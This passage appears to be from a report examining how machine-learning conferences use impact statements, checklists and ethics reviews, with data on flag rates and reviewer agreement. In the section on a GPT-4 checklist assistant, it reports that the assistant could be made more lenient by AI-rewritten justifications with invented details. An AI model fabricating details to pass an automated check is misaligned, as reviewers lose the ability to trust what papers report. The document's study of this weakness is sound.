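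Even in accepted papers, the published statement may differ from what the authors first wrote. Reviewers answered a question about whether each statement was adequate, and authors could revise their papers after reading the reviews. Some of the better passages may be responses to a reviewer's criticism, in which case they are evidence of what reviewers noticed rather than what authors noticed on their own.

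Nobody measured changes to the research. Almost all the 2020 evidence concerns the third of the five levels, writing about harms, and authors wrote because the conference required it. The removal of problematic datasets is an exception, but it resulted from ethics review, not from the impact statement.

NeurIPS could have tested whether writing about harm changes later research by requiring statements from a random half of authors and comparing the two groups' new projects a year later. The groups would not have been completely separate, because authors talk to one another, but a large difference would have been the first good evidence of an effect.

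The requirement also lasted for only one conference. Ashurst and colleagues think this is too short to judge its potential, because good examples, guidance and incentives take years to develop. Authors planning their next projects in the summer of 2020 might have expected to write another statement and chosen their data with that in mind. But by March 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues had announced the checklist.

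## How have authors answered since NeurIPS moved to a checklist?

NeurIPS had already introduced a checklist in 2019 on reproducibility, which concerns whether other researchers can repeat an experiment and get the same result. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted to combine it with the impact statement and make both part of writing the paper, so they put the new checklist in the template authors use to format submissions. A student who opened the template a month before the deadline would see the question about societal harm then, though probably after she had collected her photographs.

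The chairs tried to keep the burden small. Authors answered yes, no or "n/a", could add a short justification, and could discuss harm wherever it fitted best in the paper. The chairs promised not to reject papers merely for a "no", and planned to tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harms. But unlike the 2020 statement, the discussion of harm counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impacts, though authors could use it for another experiment instead.

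Authors also got more guidance. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the conference had not previously explained in public what it would consider an ethical problem. They tell authors to comment on foreseeable applications, including any that could injure people or damage the environment, and to check their data for personal information and bias.

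### Fewer authors wrote about harm

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) used software to search the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. A year earlier, about nine in ten papers included some attempt at an impact statement.

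The software could have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had not flagged and found no discussion of societal impact in any. A dozen is a small sample, but even if the software had missed a discussion in a fifth of the 1,566, the share of papers with one would still be under half.

Many authors in 2020 therefore probably wrote about society only because they had to, though the page limit may also have discouraged some in 2021. The drop matters less if most of those who stopped were theorists with little to say. The remaining discussions in the main text had a median of 113 words, slightly fewer than in 2020.

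### Who authors thought was responsible

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements to see whether authors thought they could prevent harm and whether they took responsibility for doing so.

| What authors wrote | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described benefits, usually alongside harms | 84 | 36% |
| Warned against use outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Warned of malicious users | 33 | 14% |
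| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| Traced harm to biased data or a biased earlier model | 23 | 10% |
| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
| Carried out a way to reduce harm | 5 | 2% |

(Liu and colleagues print 14% beside the 23 statements about bias, but 23 is 10% of 231.)

Authors often left the problem to other people. Some told practitioners to take "care", with little advice on how, and some left it to future work. Others argued that their paper had only the problems common to its subfield. One paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, acknowledged that such methods have problems with fairness and privacy but expected its own method to add no new ones.

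Liu and colleagues interpret many of these passages as signs that authors felt they had little control or denied responsibility. The strongest support for this reading is that few authors discussed how to reduce harm, although the ethics guidelines had asked them to. Even the five statements that reported a remedy may make their authors seem more concerned about harm than they were. One presented an algorithm that needs less computing as a way to reduce the environmental harm of training large models, but researchers might well have developed it for its speed alone.

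The warnings about malicious users are harder to interpret. An author who writes that someone could use her video software for surveillance has anticipated a harm, but she can still decide whether to release the code. Liu and colleagues suspect that when authors describe harms as outside their control, they may even strengthen their belief that they are not responsible for them. Their study could not test this because it examined only what authors wrote.

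The malicious uses were mostly familiar, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though one paper mentioned biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues advise authors to consider well-intentioned users too. With the face dataset, a charity searching for missing children could act on a false match and accuse an innocent family. Restricting access would not prevent that, because the charity would probably qualify for it, but a clear account of how often the software makes mistakes might.

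### How authors replied to ethics reviewers

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers, including every accepted paper that went through ethics review. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample may leave out the worst disputes.

In 67 of the reviews, the ethics reviewer raised a substantive concern such as bias, privacy or a questionable dataset. Some of these concerns were more specific than the typical impact statement. One reviewer warned that voice-conversion software could help white supremacists harass people. Another pointed out that marketers and police would want a method that identifies individuals from a few of their decisions. In 21 reviews, the concern was about conference policy, such as missing details of IRB approval.

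Ethics reviewers mostly recommended changes to the paper. In 64 reviews they suggested adding material, and in only six did they suggest removing something. In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked them to help reduce harm, though sometimes that only meant discussing possible protections. One reviewer told authors they did not have to "fix" two concerns, but should be able to explain how the concerns affected their view of the model's value.

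Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and accepted at least some of the advice each time. They also defended their work, mentioning its benefits in 15 cases, limiting the situations in which people should use it in 12, correcting the reviewer in 11 and citing other research in six. Authors hoping for acceptance have a reason to agree with reviewers, and NeurIPS didn't check whether they had followed the advice unless it had made acceptance conditional on doing so.

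In one exchange, an ethics reviewer recommended that authors stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The authors promised to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier paper had. It seems more likely that they had never considered the dataset's problems than that they had weighed and accepted them.

Ethics reviewers sometimes spread responsibility as widely as authors did. In 14 reviews, they described a problem as belonging to the subfield or the whole field. One reviewer argued that responsibility for using two established datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". It would be unfair to punish one team for a common practice, but the practice will continue if every team can use this defence.

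### What NeurIPS asks in 2026

The question about societal impact has changed since then. In 2023, NeurIPS asked whether authors had discussed negative impacts "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Question 10 in NeurIPS's *Formatting Instructions* (2026) omits that condition and covers both positive and negative impacts. Authors must justify their answer in a sentence or two, but "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection.

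Under the guidance, authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, gives wrong results or is misused. They need to point out a negative application only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, an author who improves image generators may mention deepfakes, but one with a general algorithm for training neural networks need not. This is a better test than the 2020 exemption for authors who foresaw no particular application, because a reader can judge whether a path is direct.

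The answers are still hard to interpret. Consider three imaginary authors:

- A mathematician thinks her theorem will affect society eventually, but in no particular way. She answers "No" and explains that the work is foundational.
- Her colleague, with a similar theorem, answers "N/A", which under this question means that the work has no societal impact.
- A third author describes how his method will help hospitals, does not mention harm and also answers "N/A". His own paragraph contradicts that answer, and he should have written "No".

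The first two probably gave the matter equal thought, and the third may have given it less. A count of yes, no and "N/A" answers would therefore show little about foresight unless someone also read the justifications and the papers.

Question 9 is more demanding, because authors must state whether their research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS code of ethics. According to the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), anyone who creates a dataset about real people should ask for their explicit consent or explain why this was impossible. The student could truthfully answer "Yes" to question 10 after writing one sentence about missing children and another about surveillance. For question 9, she might get away with writing that nobody can contact a million people, but she would at least have to admit that she had not asked them.

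### The ready-made sentence at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, requires an impact statement from every author. Under ICML's *Call For Papers* (2026), the statement goes in a separate section and does not count towards the page limit. If the work's consequences are well established ones for machine learning, authors may copy ICML's own statement that the work aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

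Authors can copy this text word for word, so a computer could easily count how often they do. The count would show how many declined to discuss particular harms, but not whether they had considered the question or pasted the text without reading it. ICML gives authors one reason to hesitate by warning that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

ICML's *Research Ethics* page describes when authors should write more. They should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but they need not deal fully with speculative uses of a general method. The page also notes that the European Union's AI Act bans systems that build face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet. The student would be unwise to use the ready-made text, whether or not the ban would apply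 to an academic dataset.

The 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), includes a question for reviewers on how authors have dealt with the societal impact of their work. Dissatisfied reviewers should suggest improvements.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is less strict. Its *Author Guidelines* (2027) require authors to read and acknowledge a code of ethics, but an ethics statement is optional and recommended only for papers that may raise ethical issues, such as those with sensitive data.

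| Conference | Discussion of harm | Space |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Optional, but authors must answer the checklist | Within nine pages, or in an appendix |
| ICML 2026 | Compulsory, but authors may use the supplied text | Outside the page limit |
| ICLR 2027 | Optional | Up to one page, outside the page limit |

### If a language model wrote the statement

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors have a language model draft their discussion of harm without telling readers. NeurIPS does not require authors to declare models used only for writing. ICML allows authors to use models for writing and holds them responsible for the result. *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* required authors to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure if a model proposed hypotheses or helped with a proof,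 but only recommends disclosure if a model helped brainstorm or draft parts of the paper.

In 2020, a thoughtful statement was some evidence that at least one author had thought about harm, but today it may not be, because a chatbot could have written it. The student could give a chatbot her abstract and soon have a paragraph about stalkers, blackmail and unequal error rates. She might barely read the paragraph, though it would probably be longer and more specific than most of the 2020 statements.

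The paragraph could still be useful. If she reads about the stalker before she releases the photographs and decides to restrict access, the research has improved, no matter who thought of the problem. But the same paragraph could appear in her paper even if she had done nothing. Explaining the risks when a reviewer questioned her, or changing the project because of them, would be better evidence that she had learned.

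Language models can also check authors' answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 assistant with volunteers who planned to submit to NeurIPS 2024. For each of 15 checklist questions, the model received the author's answer, the justification and the paper, then pointed out discrepancies and suggested improvements. Only the volunteers saw its feedback.

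The assistant processed 234 submissions, and 78 authors answered a survey afterwards. More than 70% found it useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. Thirty-five described specific changes. Among the 52 who reported problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. It used GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The results cover the whole checklist, and most of its questions do not concern societal harm, so the results do not show whether anyone noticed more harms.

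In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to the assistant twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. That could reflect better papers or only longer explanations. Goldberg and colleagues also found that they could make the assistant more lenient by having AI rewrite the justifications with invented details. One model could therefore write the answer and another approve it without any researcher considering the harm.

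### Hullman's suggestion

Hullman, a co-author of the study by Liu and colleagues, thinks authors should discuss impacts in the part of the paper that covers related work, and should cite research that criticises similar technology. They would add their own ideas only where the critics had left something out. She gives four reasons:

- Authors have little incentive to be frank about their own work, while critics have more freedom.
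- Authors do not know how reviewers judge an impact statement, but they know that reviewers expect them to cite relevant research.
- Machine-learning researchers seldom have training in social questions, so they should first consult people who do.
- Authors often write the related-work section early, so they might find a problem in time to respond.

Hullman is least confident about the last reason, but it may be the most valuable. If the student looked for criticism of face datasets while planning her own, she could read about consent before copying anything. The researchers Do and colleagues interviewed wanted a collection of past mistakes, and citations to critical work could gradually provide one.

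Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on the harms of their work before anyone uses it. Hullman accepts that authors know the details best. But she finds it contradictory to believe that seeing the consequences takes careful reflection and also that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

One commenter on her post predicted that authors would search for any critical paper just before the deadline, then copy the same few citations from one another even after better research had appeared. The commenter preferred empty statements because they only waste time. The objection is serious, and language models make it worse. NeurIPS already reports many cases of invented citations in literature reviews. However, a reviewer can more easily check whether a cited paper exists and supports the point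 than whether an author has reflected.

The suggestion is also better suited to known harms than to new ones. The first team to build a new kind of system may find no critics to cite, and would have to work out the possible harms itself. Hullman says she does not advocate impact statements and doubts that they are useful in their present form. She claims only that, if conferences require them, authors would find them easier to write and would write better ones by following her suggestion. She notes that researchers could test this.

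### A compulsory statement or a flexible question

A compulsory statement gets more authors to discuss the effects of their work, as the fall from nine in ten papers to one in three suggests. It may also protect authors who admit a serious harm, because when the discussion is optional, they may look worse to reviewers than rivals who keep quiet, even if the conference tells reviewers to reward honesty. But it produces more empty text and takes up the time of theorists who have nothing useful to add.

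The two rules are more similar in practice than they appear, because neither requires authors to name a harm. An ICML author can paste two sentences, and a NeurIPS author can write "N/A" with a brief reason. One advantage of ICML's rule is that a longer discussion does not take space from the experiments. NeurIPS could copy this without making the discussion compulsory.

A flexible question with space outside the page limit seems better for most papers. Papers that release risky data or models need something stricter, and what their authors did matters more than how much they wrote. Question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist comes close to this because it covers safeguards for releasing high-risk models and scraped datasets. To answer "Yes", the student would have to describe a safeguard she had put in place, such as checking who wants the photographs before handing them over, rather than mention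 surveillance in general terms.

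## Do reviewers pick out the papers that raise ethical concerns?

Technical reviewers raise most of the ethics flags at NeurIPS. Nearly all of these reviewers are machine-learning researchers, so their flags can be used to test whether researchers recognise possible harm. Flagging is easier than anticipating harm in one's own project, because the review form includes a question about ethics and a reviewer loses nothing by finding a problem. It belongs at the second level of the five-level scale, noticing harms when prompted.

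### How a flag leads to an ethics review

NeurIPS tried ethics review on a small scale in 2020 and expanded it the following year. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the steps:

1. A technical reviewer ticked a box on the review form and could say what expertise the paper needed, such as privacy or law. Area chairs could also flag papers.
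2. Once the technical reviews were in, an algorithm assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, from a pool of 105.
3. The ethics reviewers joined the paper's committee, wrote their reviews and could discuss the paper with the authors, the technical reviewers and the area chair.
4. If they raised a serious problem, the conference's ethics and programme chairs weighed everyone's comments and made the final decision.

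The ethics reviewers had little time because their work overlapped with the period when authors reply to technical reviews. NeurIPS did not require them to read whole papers, but they found it hard to judge a paper without doing so. The checklist answers showed where authors had discussed harm but did not give the reviewers enough information.

NeurIPS asks ethics reviewers to confirm or dismiss the flag, look for concerns that the technical reviewers missed, and consider whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks. They may conclude that there is no problem.

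### Why the chairs wanted to educate authors

Bengio and colleagues describe ethics reviews at this early stage as "educational, not prohibitive", meant to prompt authors to reflect. Unlike in 2020, ethics reviewers read all flagged papers, including those that scored poorly in technical review, so that authors could use the advice in their next version. A conference that only wanted to keep harmful papers out would not need ethics reviews of technically weak papers, since it would reject them anyway.

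The ethics chairs of NAACL, a conference on language processing, had similar aims that year. NAACL (2021) calls its goals primarily "pedagogical". The chairs thought no process could catch every unethical paper, and that it made little sense to call a paper wholly ethical or wholly unethical.

Whether reviewers flag a paper depends partly on what they expect the flag to do. They may flag a suspicion if they expect it to bring the authors advice, but will hesitate if they expect it to get the paper rejected. NeurIPS reviewers had reason to be unsure, because the conference kept the power to reject papers on ethical grounds. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. Technical and ethics reviewers also said they needed more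 information about what the flag was for.

### What reviewers flagged in 2021

Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions in 2021 (2.9%). The most common reasons were inappropriate applications or impact (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). Research integrity included plagiarism, which is unrelated to foreseeing harm and which the chairs later said they had listed by mistake. Reviewers flagged only 34 papers for bias and fairness, although bias is the most common ethics topic in US courses and 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in it.

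Of the flagged papers, 97% had a flag from only one reviewer, and just eight had flags from two or more. Nearly every submission had at least three reviewers, so typically two or more people had read the same paper and not flagged it. Some of them may have seen a colleague's flag and thought one was enough, in which case the 97% exaggerates how much reviewers disagreed.

### The same papers before two committees

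An experiment that year avoided this problem. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, chose a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. The committees did not know that a paper had a duplicate, so neither could rely on the other's flags. After early withdrawals and rejections, 882 papers remained:

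| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 |

(Each paper had its own pair of committees, so "first" and "second" stand for the two sets of reviews.)

Of the 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three in common. If both had flagged papers at random, the overlap would have averaged about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and it would have reached three or more only about one time in fifty. Reviewers were therefore probably responding to something in the papers. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it too only about 13% of the time.

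The two committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers (96%), but nearly all of that agreement comes from papers that neither committee flagged. If each had flagged about one paper in forty at random, they would have agreed on about 838.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. Kappa is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here it is (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11.

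This estimate rests on only three shared papers. Kappa would have been 0.02 with one shared paper and 0.20 with five, which are also low values. The NeurIPS committees in the same experiment also disagreed about quality, making different accept-or-reject recommendations on 203 papers. Kappa for accept-or-reject recommendations works out at about 0.34, so the committees agreed more on which papers to accept than on which ones needed an ethics review.

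Poor agreement does not prove that reviewers failed to notice harms, because reviewers with the same worry may record it differently. One may mention surveillance in her written comments without ticking the box, while another ticks it. Better instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement. Whatever the cause, whether authors got ethical advice depended heavily on who reviewed their paper.

### How often ethics reviewers agreed

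Two ethics reviewers read 202 of the flagged papers in 2021. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one of the two saw no ethical issue in 61% of these papers, and that the pair split in 42% of that group. As shares of all the papers with two ethics reviews, the results are:

| Ethics reviewers' judgement | Share | Papers, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% | 79 |
| One saw an issue | 26% | 52 |
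| Neither saw an issue | 35% | 71 |

The ethics reviewers therefore agreed about three quarters of the time, with a kappa of about 0.49. The technical reviewers' kappa was 0.11, but their task was different. They had to find a few problem papers among thousands, while the ethics reviewers judged a small group of papers that somebody had already picked out.

By the ethics reviewers' standard, at least a third of these flags were mistaken. The figure rises to 61% if a flag counts as correct only when both ethics reviewers saw an issue. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance because the results were badly presented. This may partly explain why conference organisers accepted flagged papers less often than others.

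The ethics reviewers' answers about whether authors had acknowledged a problem are more puzzling. For 82% of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer ticked a box saying the authors had not acknowledged the issue. But at least one saw an issue in only 65% of the papers. So for at least 17% of the papers, a reviewer reported that the authors had not acknowledged an issue that neither reviewer thought existed. Perhaps some ticked "not acknowledged" when there was nothing to acknowledge. For 43% of the papers that at least one reviewer marked "not acknowledged", the other reviewer thought the authors had acknowledged the issue adequately.

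Bengio and colleagues do not expect perfect agreement, but they suggest clearer guidance on what counts as an ethical issue and what authors must do to address it.

### Papers that nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. In both searches, they found papers that should have gone to ethics review but that no reviewer had flagged. The ethics chairs ran a similar search in 2022, with terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear ethical issues.

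Newspapers had reported on the dangers of face recognition for years, so these harms met Hecht and colleagues' undemanding test of wide media coverage. The reviewers who did not raise the harms may have known about them. Conferences choose reviewers who know a paper's subject, and someone who works on face recognition every day may see nothing unusual in a million copied photographs. She may also think that a sentence about privacy is enough.

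A search like this would probably find the student's face dataset even if all her reviewers overlooked it. But the chairs have to know what to search for, so the method works only for harms that are already familiar. A paper that introduces a new kind of danger will rarely contain their search terms.

Neither group of chairs says how many papers the searches found, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that misses are hard to count. The duplicate reviews allow a rough guess at how many papers raise ethical concerns. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If there are few, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch. The same method applied to the two sets of flags gives 23 × 22 ÷ 3, or about 169 papers, which is 19% of the 882.

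That estimate is probably too high, because many flags were mistaken. If half were mistaken but the three shared ones were all correct, the estimate falls to about 42 papers. Even then, each committee would have found only about a quarter of the papers that needed an ethics review. The calculation also treats every problem as equally easy to spot. If both committees tended to catch the same obvious cases, they missed more of the subtle ones than this estimate implies.

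To measure directly how many ethical problems reviewers miss, a conference could mix a random sample of unflagged papers with the flagged ones, give them all to ethics reviewers without revealing which were which, and count the problems in each group. Reviewing 300 extra papers twice each would take 120 ethics reviewers at five papers apiece. That is a lot of work for a one-year experiment, but feasible for NeurIPS, which had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025.

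### Does a lower flag rate mean better ethics?

NeurIPS has published these totals:

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track only | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

From 2022 on, the totals include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), where flags are much more common.

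The ethics review chairs of NeurIPS (2023) reported that the overall rate of flagged papers had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77%. They were especially pleased that the number of flagged papers in the datasets track had fallen slightly, although submissions had more than doubled. They interpreted these trends as a sign that the research community was taking ethics more seriously.

Their own figures give several reasons for doubt. The 2022 chairs, Luccioni and colleagues, reported that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track that year, but the 2023 chairs put those numbers at 362 and 112. By the earlier count, flags in the datasets track rose to 107 in 2023. The share of that track's papers that were flagged still fell to 11%, from 18% by the earlier count or 25% by the later one.

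NeurIPS had also changed the review form. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without saying what was wrong with it. Luccioni and colleagues had to read 115 main-track papers because nobody had named an area of concern, and they found no apparent issue in 103 of them. From 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area. This change alone could have reduced the number of careless flags.

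The effect is large enough to reverse the trend in the main track. According to the 2023 chairs, reviewers gave no area for 80 of the 362 papers flagged there in 2022. Without those 80, the 2022 rate falls from 3.5% to 2.7%, below the 3.2% for 2023. Flags that named an area therefore became more common, although some reviewers in 2023 may have picked one only because they had to.

The chairs also reported that reviewers had flagged bias and fairness at nearly triple the previous year's rate, but they appear to have divided the 2023 numbers by the 2022 total. Reviewers flagged 122 papers for bias in 2023, which the chairs report as 33.7%, the result of dividing by the 362 flags from 2022. The correct share of 2023's 395 main-track flags is 30.9%, about 2.4 times the previous year's 13.0%. Part of that increase must come from the new rule, since reviewers now had to choose a category for flags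 they would once have left blank.

The following year's figures are harder to reconcile with the chairs' view. In its fact sheet, NeurIPS (2024) reports 958 flagged papers, 5.5% of submissions. The datasets track had grown again, but if the flag rate in each track had stayed at its 2023 level, the overall rate would have been only about 4%. The chairs' reasoning would imply that researchers had suddenly begun to take ethics less seriously, and nobody has suggested that they did.

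A flag rate depends on both how many papers have problems and how readily reviewers report them. It falls when authors take more care and rises when reviewers do. The fall in the datasets track is the best evidence for the chairs' view, but the track also doubled in size, so the later papers may differ from the earlier ones.

No count of flagged papers appears to be public for 2025 or 2026. NeurIPS's fact sheet for 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377 the year before, but not the number of flagged papers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) does not mention ethics flags.

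### How other conferences handle flags

Other conferences have tried to filter out mistaken flags before they reach an ethics reviewer:

| Conference | Flagged papers | After the chairs' first check |
|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 went to ethics reviewers |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 had detailed discussion by the ethics committee |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 needed a full ethics review |

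NAACL published a list of ethics questions a month before its submission deadline and asked technical reviewers to consider them for every paper. The reviewers flagged 8% of main-track papers, almost three times the NeurIPS rate that year. The questions may have helped them notice more concerns. NAACL papers may also raise more concerns than NeurIPS papers, because language research relies heavily on social media posts and paid annotators, while many NeurIPS papers are theoretical.

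The NAACL chairs asked reviewers who had flagged a paper without giving a reason to either supply one or untick the box. Most of the papers the chairs removed from the flagged list had been flagged without a reason. Two ethics reviewers then read each remaining paper. Neither worked in the same country as the paper's authors, a rule meant to protect ethics reviewers from repercussions.

ACL Rolling Review, a shared system that reviews papers for several language conferences, requires reviewers to justify in writing why they flagged a paper for ethics review. But *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reports that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive with the justification field empty or with an entry such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Reviewers who write that there are no ethical concerns presumably misunderstood the form and did not mean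 to flag the paper.

Other reviewers flag papers because an optional ethics section is missing, or assume that any paper on sensitive data, medicine or hate speech needs an ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran want reviewers to flag specific problems in how researchers did the work or how people might use it, and warn that too many flags burden the process and can delay valuable research. If a reviewer already knows that the authors lacked proper consent, she should usually say so in her own review.

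Careful filtering does seem to leave mostly papers with real problems. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) gives results for 56 papers that went through full ethics review at the association's main conference. One had no issues, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and the ethics committee recommended rejecting four. By comparison, when two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper at NeurIPS in 2021, both found nothing wrong about a third of the time.

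However, the standard for a real problem is open to question. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a "substantial ethical issue" as one that brings an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This protects authors from an ethics reviewer's personal views. But if most researchers in a field copy people's posts or photographs without asking, doing so for another paper is within the norms, however much harm it causes.

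ICLR's programme chairs sorted flagged papers under the rules described in ICLR (2023). They handled suspected plagiarism themselves and sent possibly offensive language to the ethics committee. They also handled papers on models that might be biased, unless the model had been deployed or could do immediate harm. This saves the committee's time, but it keeps the committee from reviewing more distant harms, which take the most foresight to anticipate. Those include harms from new research datasets, which usually haven't been deployed anywhere.

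ICLR also gave priority to papers that scored above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed weaker ones only if it was considering them for acceptance. Researchers who submitted weak papers therefore missed the advice that NeurIPS and NAACL deliberately gave to everyone. However, the programme chairs and senior area chairs discussed ethical concerns in their final meetings, including concerns about papers that no reviewer had flagged.

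### The NeurIPS process in 2026

In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a second round that follows the main reviews and "is not a disciplinary or punitive process". Ethics reviewers read up to five papers each. They advise the technical reviewers and chairs on risks and suggest ways to reduce them, but they can't reject a paper. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and researchers whose papers are accepted may choose whether to publish their ethics reviews.

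NeurIPS tells technical reviewers to request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejecting the paper if it proved correct. Reviewers who make a request should not lower the paper's score before the ethics reviewers have replied. To get expert advice, they choose from eight areas of major concern, including human rights; deception; and data privacy, copyright and consent.

This should reduce trivial flags. But authors whose papers raise a moderate concern may no longer hear from an ethics reviewer, and they now depend on technical reviewers to raise it in the ordinary review. In 2021, such authors were among those the chairs most wanted to educate.

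Reviewers can tick a separate box for a clear, major concern that needs no expert opinion. They explain the concern in their review, and the area chair deals with it without an ethics review. NeurIPS's example is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal. If the student stated openly in her paper that she had copied a million faces without asking anyone, a confident reviewer might tick this box, while an uncertain one would ask for a privacy expert. Future counts of ethics reviews would include only the uncertain reviewer's case. NeurIPS would also need to publish the number of clear concerns to show how often reviewers recognise harm.

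## Do authors change their research after an ethics flag?

Authors have the most reason to respond to an ethics flag when a conference wants to publish their paper but can still reject it. NeurIPS was in that position in 2020 with two papers on person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in footage from different cameras. Both papers used DukeMTMC, a dataset of video recorded on Duke University's campus. Its creators had withdrawn it in 2019.

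Three of the four technical reviewers of *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020) originally recommended accepting it, at least marginally, according to the NeurIPS decision. They lowered their scores to just below acceptance after ethics reviewers objected that many students filmed for a dataset it used had probably not known about the cameras. The area chair thought it unfair to reject the paper over the dataset alone, because the dataset had been withdrawn fairly recently and papers at another leading conference that year still used it.

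NeurIPS accepted the paper on the condition that its authors remove every DukeMTMC result, tell readers that the dataset was no longer available and should not be used, and reproduce their findings with other data. The programme chairs checked the final version and confirmed that it met these conditions. In the revised abstract, Ge and colleagues (2020) report gains on two other datasets. NeurIPS set the same conditions for the second paper, *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020), which also met them.

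Replacing the data is a change to the research, the fifth of the five levels, but it addressed only one of the concerns. An ethics reviewer of the first paper had warned that the method could help malicious people follow someone across several cameras without consent. Testing the method on different footage doesn't make it any less useful for that.

### What conferences demanded before acceptance

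Other papers had easier conditions to meet. The NeurIPS 2020 chairs, quoted in the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), asked some authors only to revise the text of their papers to include a clearer discussion of risks and ways to reduce them.

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors take specific measures to reduce harm, and it eventually accepted all eight. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues explain that the necessary changes were too difficult to complete before the deadline for final versions.

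NAACL reports that its ethics chairs considered 30 flagged papers that could still be accepted that year, and recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four. Others made the final decisions, and NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* lists seven conditional acceptances. Most of these authors had to clarify how they had treated the people they studied, what their IRB had approved and whether their data collection complied with websites' terms of service. Authors who had done everything properly could meet such a condition by writing a paragraph, but those who hadn't could do little by then, which is one reason the programme chairs thought ethics review should happen before submission.

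| Conference | Conditional acceptances | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 7 | At least two accepted after replacing their data |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 8 | All accepted |
| NAACL 2021 | 7 | Six accepted, one rejected |
| ICLR 2023 | 5 | Not published |

At the two conferences with complete results, 14 of the 15 conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted. Authors comply when publication depends on it, though the chairs may have reserved conditional acceptance for problems that authors could fix in a few weeks.

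Conferences have published less about later cases. In the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track, the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 papers. They judged the problems minor in two papers, serious in 25, and severe enough in four that they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance. Luccioni and colleagues left the final decisions on those four to the track's chairs and do not report what was decided. The 2023 NeurIPS report does not include outcomes for the flagged papers.

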